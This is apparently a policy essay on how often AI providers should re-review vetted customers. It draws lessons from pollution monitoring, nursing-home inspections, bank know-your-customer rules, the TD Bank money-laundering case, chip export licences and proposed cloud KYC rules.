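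Nobody knows the true drift rate either, since providers don't publish it, but the total cost is not very sensitive to a wrong guess. If the real rate is four times the provider's estimate, the provider will wait twice as long between checks as it should, and the total cost will be 25% higher than necessary. A tenfold error in the estimate, in either direction, adds 74%.

A provider can start with a rough guess of how often uses change and improve it by recording how many changes each round of reviews finds. It could also plan its checks for the worst plausible rate of change. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a schedule of this kind, which keeps the worst-case cost as low as possible when the chance of failure is unknown.

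### Customers who learn the calendar

A customer, unlike a generator, might behave better in the week before an inspection. Tarn, for example, could pause its client work shortly before each review and resume it afterwards.

Air pollution in the United States provides good evidence of this. To save money, many monitoring sites measure fine particles only every sixth day, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare those days with the days in between. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county had recently been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Sites with daily monitoring had no such gap.

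The gap suggests that somebody was cutting pollution temporarily. Zou also found that cities were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days. The agency's watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), also examined these predictable schedules. According to Oil & Gas Watch, the office found a risk of underreported pollution, but its analyses did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

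Inspections can be predictable even if nobody announces the date. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (2026), Gandhi, Olenski and Shi studied American nursing homes, which get a surprise inspection about once a year. Another inspection is very unlikely for roughly the first 35 weeks after the last one. Nursing homes used this period to reduce staffing and care, and patients were more likely to die during it. Differences in the patients over the inspection cycle were too small to explain the pattern.

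The researchers then modeled what would happen if inspections were equally likely at any time. They estimated that this change would save 10% more lives with the same number of inspections, or nearly 90 a year on top of the 886 they credit to current inspections. Doing 10% more inspections on the current schedule would save as many. The change would also leave regulators with 2.7% less information about quality in an average week, because some inspections would come too soon after the last one and others too late.

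### Fixed dates, surprise reviews and triggers

Surprise reviews are less efficient than scheduled ones for customers who don't adapt to the review schedule. If a review is equally likely on any day, the average wait after a change is T instead of T/2, because some gaps between reviews are very long. In the first example, the provider would have to review customers every 3.8 months on average, and the total cost would rise from $894 to $1,265 a year.

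An automatic trigger, such as an alarm based on the running total of unfamiliar web domains, can reduce the cost considerably. Suppose it immediately catches 80% of changes and gives one false alarm per customer every five years. Then 0.4% of customers a year would drift without setting it off, and the best interval for the remaining reviews would be exactly one year.

| Method | Average time between scheduled or surprise reviews | Yearly cost per customer |
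|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 5.4 months | $894 |
| Surprise dates | 3.8 months | $1,265 |
| Trigger, with a yearly review as backup | 12 months | $443, plus the cost of building the trigger |

The trigger is the cheapest method here, but its 80% catch rate is an assumption that a provider would have to test. If the actual rate is much lower, yearly reviews will be too rare. A trigger that relies on customers' own reports will also miss those who most want to hide something.

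Surprise reviews cost $371 more than fixed-date reviews, so they are worthwhile only if at least about 7% of drifted customers can evade every fixed review. This assumes that a customer who does so keeps its access for another three years. Surprise reviews are most useful for detecting things that a customer can stop for a week, such as client work or careless handling of access keys. A fixed date works just as well for detecting a change of ownership, because the customer can't easily undo it for the review.

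Economic theory supports using both scheduled and random inspections. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, found that fixed dates are best when an inspector mainly wants information, and random dates are best when the aim is to keep a firm making an effort. When both matter, the best policy leaves a firm alone for a set time after an inspection. When that time ends, the inspector checks some firms again right away and picks at random from the rest. For an AI provider, this would mean that a customer who had just passed a review could expect no further check for a month or two, but could not expect to go a year without one.

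A simpler option is to review each customer on one random day in every six-month window. This raises the average delay only from three months to three and a half. But a customer reviewed in January would know that the next review wouldn't come until at least July, so the provider should keep a small chance of a second review in the same window.

Fixed dates have a further advantage if customers are supposed to report their own changes. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspector who wants a firm both to comply and to admit when it doesn't. In the model, regular inspections achieved the most compliance, and the inspector suspended them during periods of non-compliance that the firm had reported itself. OpenAI already requires customers to report changes, so it could, for example, postpone a routine review for a customer who reports one. The result applies to long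 relationships in which both sides value the future, so it doesn't cover someone using a stolen key.

Announced checks can also have lasting benefits. The Ontario Trucking Association's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains* describes a study of nearly 10 million American truck inspections. Large firms improved their compliance before announced campaigns, and the improvement lasted for weeks afterwards. About 5% of drivers who owned a single truck stayed off the road instead. A large AI customer might likewise use an announced review to fix its records, while a very small one could stop using its account for a few days.

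### The burden on small firms

A review takes about as much work for a small customer as for a large one. If reviews cost $447 a year, they would equal 22% of a $2,000 annual model bill, but only 0.02% of a $2 million one. The customer's own paperwork is also a bigger burden for small customers. A bank already employs people who read security alerts around the clock, whereas a three-person firm may have to take someone away from paid work.

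Large firms can also influence the design. The customers who helped Anthropic develop Enterprise Frontier Safeguards included a quarter of the Fortune 100, and Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. The system sends alerts to the customer's security team, so it suits companies that have one.

Small AI providers face a similar problem. The extra 1% of computing grows with a provider's traffic, so it gives no one much advantage, but developing and testing the classifiers costs about the same at any size. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the latest Constitutional Classifiers. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which a start-up with one team can't do.

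Because the fixed costs are high, it makes sense to share them, and to check more often once somebody has paid them. In the EPA figures that Zou cites, monitoring the air every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year per site, and daily monitoring cost about $41,000. Six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much, because most of the money went on having a monitor there at all. A shared auditor or a common set of tests could spare small AI companies from building everything themselves.

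Charging for reviews in proportion to use would be better than exempting small customers, because a thief can do as much damage with a three-person firm's access as with a bank's. If a provider has 10,000 vetted customers who together spend $1 billion a year, reviewing all of them every 5.4 months costs about 0.45% of that revenue. A customer that spends $2,000 a year would pay $9 a year for reviews, and one that spends $2 million would pay about $9,000.

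Small customers could also accept tighter limits in return for fewer reviews. If a cap on usage reduces the possible harm by three-quarters, the best interval between reviews doubles to almost 11 months. A cap helps with harm that grows with use, such as mass fraud, but not with an attack that needs only a few well-chosen requests.

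## Have continuing checks worked in banking and export control?

Banks have had decades to learn how to check the same customers repeatedly, while AI companies have had only a few years. Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify customers, understand their business and watch for activity that doesn't fit it. The main American law, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970. Investigators make heavy use of the reports banks file under it, but the checks are expensive, most alerts produce nothing useful, and nobody knows what share of criminal money the checks stop.

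### How a bank watches its customers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for these checks. *Recommendation 10*, as reproduced by FATF's Caribbean regional body (CFATF), requires banks to find out who owns and controls a company and why it wants the account. Banks must then scrutinise the company's transactions for as long as the relationship lasts, to make sure they fit what the bank knows about the customer, its business and its risk.

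Suppose a bakery opens an account and tells the bank it expects to deposit about $6,000 in cash a month. The bank records this in a customer profile, along with the owners' names and a risk rating. Software compares the bakery's transactions with the profile and with patterns typical of money laundering. If the bakery starts depositing $90,000 a month, the software alerts an analyst, who may find a harmless explanation, such as a second shop. Otherwise the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the authorities. However, BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were at the Heart of the FinCEN Files* points out that banks can still process a transaction they have reported and keep the profit.

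*Ongoing Due Diligence on the Business Relationship* (2022), guidance from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), tells banks to compare a customer's later activity with the profile from onboarding. A bakery whose cash deposits grow by 5% a month would therefore stand out eventually, unless the bank keeps adjusting the profile to match. The guidance also tells banks to use location data and IP addresses from logins, which can reveal a customer operating from a sanctioned country and might expose a stolen login.

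Banks also repeat the full check on a fixed schedule. *Always-On Compliance* (Romeo, 2025) gives typical intervals of five years for low-risk customers, three for medium-risk and one for high-risk. Under the square-root rule for review intervals, checking high-risk customers five times as often as low-risk ones makes sense if the expected harm is 25 times as high.

Events such as a change of ownership can bring a review forward. Some banks want to rely mostly on these triggers, an approach that vendors call perpetual know-your-customer. Don Johnson of the accounting firm EY told Romeo that periodic reviews are labour-intensive and not particularly effective. But he added that global banks can't rely entirely on triggers, because some countries require periodic reviews and reliable sources of triggers are not widely available.

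### American rules in 2026

US rules have the same parts. According to JD Supra's *TD Bank gets $1.3 Billion Penalty from FinCEN*, a bank must understand the purpose of each customer relationship, monitor it for suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep the customer's information up to date. In 2026 the government made one of these updates less frequent.

Until 13 February, banks had to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, every time the company opened an account. Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification for Financial Institutions* explains that banks now have to do so only when the company opens its first account, when they doubt the earlier information, or when their own risk-based procedures call for it. On 17 November, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the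 Bank Secrecy Act, proposed writing this change into its regulations. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal would also explicitly let banks ask for more information about owners.

If Tarn Security opened a second bank account two months after its sale, the old rule would have led the bank to identify the new owner. Now the bank might not check. The old rule was crude, since most companies that open another account still have the same owners, and it missed sales of companies that never opened one. But it caught some sales without anyone having to suspect a change.

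A public register of owners could have filled the gap, but in August FinCEN permanently exempted American businesses from disclosing their true owners to a federal database that banks had hoped to use, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026). The American Bankers Association says 33 million small businesses are exempt, which leaves about 12,000 foreign businesses that must still report. An AI provider would have the same difficulty finding out who had bought a private American firm.

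### What happens to the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Financial institutions also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000, which the law requires even when nothing looks suspicious.

The best figures on false alarms are old and come from a lobby group for large banks. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 of its members about 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the banks that kept records, a median of 4% of those reports led investigators to follow up with the bank. If that rate held everywhere, the numbers shrank like this:

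16,000,000 alerts → 640,000 reports → about 26,000 follow-ups.

Roughly one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. This ratio overstates the waste, because several alerts can go into one report, and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank. The survey also found that banks had labelled about 2.36 million customers as high-risk and investigators had asked about only 0.3% of them.

Other figures suggest that the reports are much more useful. IRS (2026) describes how its criminal investigators use them. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by Congress's audit office, GAO, examines the cash reports.

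| Measure | Share | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| IRS criminal investigations with a bank report about the main suspect, fiscal 2025 | Almost 89% | The report may have played no part in the case |
| IRS criminal investigations that began with a bank report, fiscal 2025 | 11.7% | Financial crime is the agency's speciality |
| Active FBI drug and organised-crime investigations with a link to reports | 47.6% | A link can be a routine cash report |
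| Active FBI terrorism investigations with a link to reports | 15.1% | The same |
| Cash reports that police opened in FinCEN's system, 2014–2023 | 5.4% | Some agencies also download reports to their own systems |

The first two rows measure different things. Bank reports rarely start an IRS investigation, but investigators nearly always find one about the suspect when they search. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, emphasises that reports mostly help after somebody has already noticed a crime. The numbers support that description, but reports can still be useful at that stage because a prosecutor with a suspect still has to prove where the money went.

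The threshold for cash reports also covers more transactions as prices rise, because nobody has updated it. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculates that this adjustment would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. With a higher threshold, the IRS would lose some evidence, because in nearly half the investigations it opened, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000. A fixed computing threshold for AI models could also come to cover more and more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper.

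#### Cost, and why banks report too much

The 19 banks in the 2017 survey employed over 14,000 people on these duties and spent about $2.4 billion. That comes to $3,750 per suspicious-activity report, although the money also paid for 5.2 million cash reports and other work. The Cato Institute estimates that the whole system costs $59 billion.

Consumer Finance Monitor describes a later Bank Policy Institute survey in which each suspicious-activity report took 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. Banks have an interest in reporting a high number, but FinCEN's estimate leaves out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. Banks and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of these reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). At 21 hours each, that would be full-time work for around 26,000 people.

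Many of the reports may be unnecessary. Court (2026), in *Testimony of John Court*, speaking for the same lobby group, told Congress that banks file too many reports because they face penalties for those they fail to file. For example, if a report costs $1,300 of staff time and missing a necessary one costs $1 million in penalties (both invented figures), a bank saves money by reporting any customer with more than a 0.13% chance of requiring a report. Court also says that pressure from examiners leads banks to label everyday customers "high risk" and then drop them, because keeping them means more work and legal exposure.

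In October 2025 FinCEN tried to reduce these defensive reports by clarifying that banks can decide when to review a customer they have already reported, and don't have to document each decision not to file. Choosing when to review saves banks work on harmless customers, but it also lets a bank save money by reviewing dangerous customers less often.

#### How much criminal money do banks intercept?

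Agencies report how much money they recover, but there are no figures for the share of criminal money that banks stop. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN programme that helps recover stolen money across borders. Its partners froze half of it and returned $95.5 million. Most of these cases involved fraud that somebody had already noticed, such as forged emails that tricked companies into paying the wrong account. IRS investigations that used bank reports also led to more than $450 million in forfeited assets over three years. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how much criminal money passed through banks undetected.

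Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that its main benefits are hard to count. The statistics omit drug dealers who keep cash in a basement because banks ask questions, and criminals who give up. Convictions are easier to count. FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025 courts convicted 2,795 FBI suspects with links to bank reports, and the IRS cites a 98% conviction rate. But neither number measures how many of those people would have gone free without the reports. Comparing these cases with similar ones that lacked bank evidence would be more informative than the conviction rate alone.

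Better records of how police use the reports would help. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that FinCEN receives only limited data on this, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). The American Bankers Association complains that a bank typically hears nothing after filing a report. A bank can't easily improve its alerts if it never learns which reports were useful.

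### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank had nearly all the parts of a monitoring programme but still failed to monitor most of its transactions. It had been warned in September 2013, when FinCEN penalised it for failing to report suspicious transactions in a fraud run by Scott Rothstein, who had moved money through its accounts in 2008 and 2009. FinCEN describes the earlier case in its order for a second, much larger penalty.

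From 2014 to 2022, the bank added no new scenarios to its monitoring software. Scenarios are rules that describe suspicious patterns, such as many cash deposits just under $10,000. The bank launched new products and criminals developed new methods, but the software kept checking for the old patterns. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* also describes how the bank deliberately excluded some types of transaction from automatic monitoring. These included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that American companies use for payments such as wages and bills. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored.

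TD Bank's senior executives knew about the deficiencies but wanted to keep costs flat, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that the bank postponed and cancelled necessary projects. Regulators concluded that parts of its programme "appeared adequate on paper", according to Fortune's *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (2024).

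Three money-laundering networks took advantage of the gap in automatic monitoring and moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One network processed over $470 million, largely by depositing cash into accounts in other people's names. Staff can see large cash deposits without any software, so the gap was probably not the only problem. Five employees helped one of the networks, and FinCEN describes an employee who took bribes in 2021 to open accounts, some for shell companies.

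In October 2024, TD became the first bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It agreed to pay about $3.09 billion and accepted five years' probation and several years of outside monitoring, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). FinCEN, which imposed $1.3 billion of the penalty, found that the bank had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

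The $670 million was about one dollar in every 27,000 of the $18.3 trillion. An executive who looked only at how often monitoring found something could easily have argued for cutting it. AI companies will be tempted to make the same argument, because high-risk customers are rare and screening costs money every day.

The share of transactions that the software examined could have exposed the problem early. A supervisor who asked for that figure each quarter would have seen that it was 8%, without having to assess any individual customer. AI providers could publish the share of traffic that their monitoring covers, broken down by model and type of customer. Anthropic's 133 million unscreened contractor chats would have shown up in such a figure if the company had counted contractors.

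#### Would the proposed rule help?

The number of violations examiners find is a poor guide to serious failures. GAO found that in fiscal years 2015 to 2018, examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised each year, but only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall programme. Court complains that examiners concentrate on paperwork and tolerate no errors. His employers would benefit from lighter supervision, but the TD case partly supports him, since the bank's paperwork was better than its monitoring.

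FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, would require a bank to update its risk assessment promptly after any change that it knows, or has reason to know, significantly alters its risks. Adopting good procedures once would not be enough, and FinCEN specifically warns against "paper programs". But if a bank has set up its programme properly, regulators could take major action over how it runs the programme only for significant or systemic failures. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action.

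TD's conduct would still be punishable under this rule, because FinCEN treats a programme that no longer fits the bank's risks as one the bank has failed to establish, and the higher threshold doesn't protect such a bank. The danger is that an examiner might find an earlier, smaller gap, such as one unmonitored new product, too minor for serious action, and the bank might then leave the next product unmonitored as well. BDO still listed the rule as a proposal in August and expects banks to get roughly 12 months to comply once FinCEN finalises it.

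### From open-ended status to yearly licences

Export regulators face a similar choice between trusting an approved customer and requiring approval again. Companies normally need a US licence to send certain American chipmaking equipment to China. Under validated end-user status, the government approved a named plant once, and suppliers could then ship specified items to it without individual licences. The approval had no expiry date, but the plant had to keep to its security commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*.

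In August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, announced that it would withdraw validated end-user status from three plants on 31 December. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) names the Chinese operations of South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix, and an Intel plant in Dalian. SK hynix had bought the Dalian plant earlier that year, but the list still carried it under Intel's name. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* reports that Taiwan's TSMC announced its Nanjing plant would lose the status on the same date.

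The agency called the programme a "loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). This is an objection to the arrangement itself, not a finding that any plant had broken its commitments, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that continuing conditions failed. It does show that an approved customer that hasn't changed can lose its status because government policy has shifted.

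Samsung and SK hynix received replacement licences that expire after one year, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. A timeline in IBS Electronics' *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses* dates the news to 30 December, a day before the old status ended. TSMC received a similar licence.

A yearly licence is a compromise that allows regular checks while limiting paperwork. Particle.news' *U.S. Issues 2026 Chip-Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC* cites an earlier US estimate that ending the status could mean up to about 1,000 licence applications a year. Under the new system, companies instead submit a plan for the year for the government to approve. Officials can now ask every year whether the owner, the products or the customers have changed. But a chip plant takes years to pay for itself,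 and its owner can't be sure of getting spare parts beyond the next 12 months. An AI provider that makes approvals expire would put similar pressure on a customer that has built its product around one model, so it should tell the customer whether it will renew well before the approval expires.

#### Where AI chips end up

AI chips raise a harder problem because the buyer can resell them. A licence to export 10,000 chips to a data centre in one country depends on who the buyer was when the licence was decided. In March 2026, the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026). Even under that rule, someone would have had to check the chips after delivery.

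Chips are at least easy to count. If an inspector picks 100 serial numbers at random from the 10,000 and finds every chip in place, the formula for test failures gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% are missing. But the owner could rent the chips over the internet to a company that isn't allowed to buy them, and the inspection would miss this because every chip would still be in its rack. Someone would also have to check who is renting them.

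### The unfinished rule for cloud companies

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers. Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer* divides the proposal into three parts. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, under a written programme similar to a bank's. The department would be able to restrict access for certain foreign customers or countries. Cloud companies would also have to report foreigners who used their computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

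The third part would have created a continuing obligation, because a customer that rented computers for an online shop in January might train a model in June. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty would apply when the cloud company knew of such training or was aware of a high probability of it, so a company couldn't avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring signs of training.

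It often wouldn't need to read the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

three times the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model could cause very large-scale harm. The cloud company has these numbers on its invoices. They don't prove that the customer is training a model, because answering millions of users' questions also takes many chips, but they are a good reason to ask.

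The proposal never became binding. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted. It rested on a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which leaves the part about training AI models with less legal support.

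A finished rule would also have a gap, because it covers only foreign customers. A foreign laboratory could set up an American company and rent through that. American companies are now exempt from disclosing their owners to the federal database, so a cloud company would have trouble finding out who owned the new customer.

### What AI companies can copy from banks

The legal duty to monitor customers may be the most useful thing to copy from banking. Because every bank has this duty, a bank that monitors its customers doesn't lose them to a competitor that promises not to. Anthropic had no such protection when it required customers to accept 30 days of data storage, and it soon began to exempt some of them.

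Banks also report suspicious activity to one agency, FinCEN, which can ask nearly 14,000 institutions whether they hold accounts for a particular suspect. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 suspects and got 64,259 positive answers, or about nine per suspect. The law also allows banks to share information with each other, and more than 65,000 suspicious-activity reports mentioned such sharing. AI companies have no common channel for reporting suspicious customers. California and New York require developers to report their own safety incidents, but a provider wouldn't learn from those reports that another had just removed Tarn.

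The comparison is weaker for monitoring. The banks at both ends of a transfer record its amount, date, sender and recipient, and a bank can compare one bakery's cash deposits with those of a thousand others. A prompt is free text that often only one company sees, and two security firms can write identical requests for opposite reasons. However, a prompt may reveal what the customer is trying to do, whereas a bank usually has to infer this from payments. An AI provider can also refuse a dangerous request before any harm occurs, while a suspicious-activity report may reach investigators long after the money has gone.

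The secrecy of bank reporting would be harder to copy. A bank can't warn a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report, because the customer could then move the money. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, by contrast, send alerts directly to the customer. A legal duty to report customers secretly would require a different design, at least for cases in which the whole organisation is under suspicion. It would also raise the objections already made to bank reporting. In August 2026, Senator Wyden's office acknowledged that bank reports give police valuable leads, but alleged that the FBI and FinCEN had also directed banks to help search the records of customers who had done nothing suspicious. Those customers never find out, so they can't object. Prompts can reveal much more about a person than payments do, so any similar search of prompts should probably require a court's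 approval.

The biggest difference is that customers can leave an AI provider more easily than they can avoid banks. A money launderer who wants to buy a house eventually has to get the money into a bank or something like one. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download a model and run it at home, where no provider has a duty to report anything. Strict duties on AI companies would therefore drive some of the worst customers to unmonitored models, though this matters less while those models are clearly weaker.

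If governments create a reporting duty for AI companies, they should not penalize only failures to report, because companies would then probably file millions of reports to protect themselves. Governments could instead define a short list of reportable events, such as a customer repeatedly seeking help with a biological weapon, and review a random sample of the cases that companies chose not to report. The receiving agency should also tell each company which of its reports were useful, so that the company can adjust its alerts.
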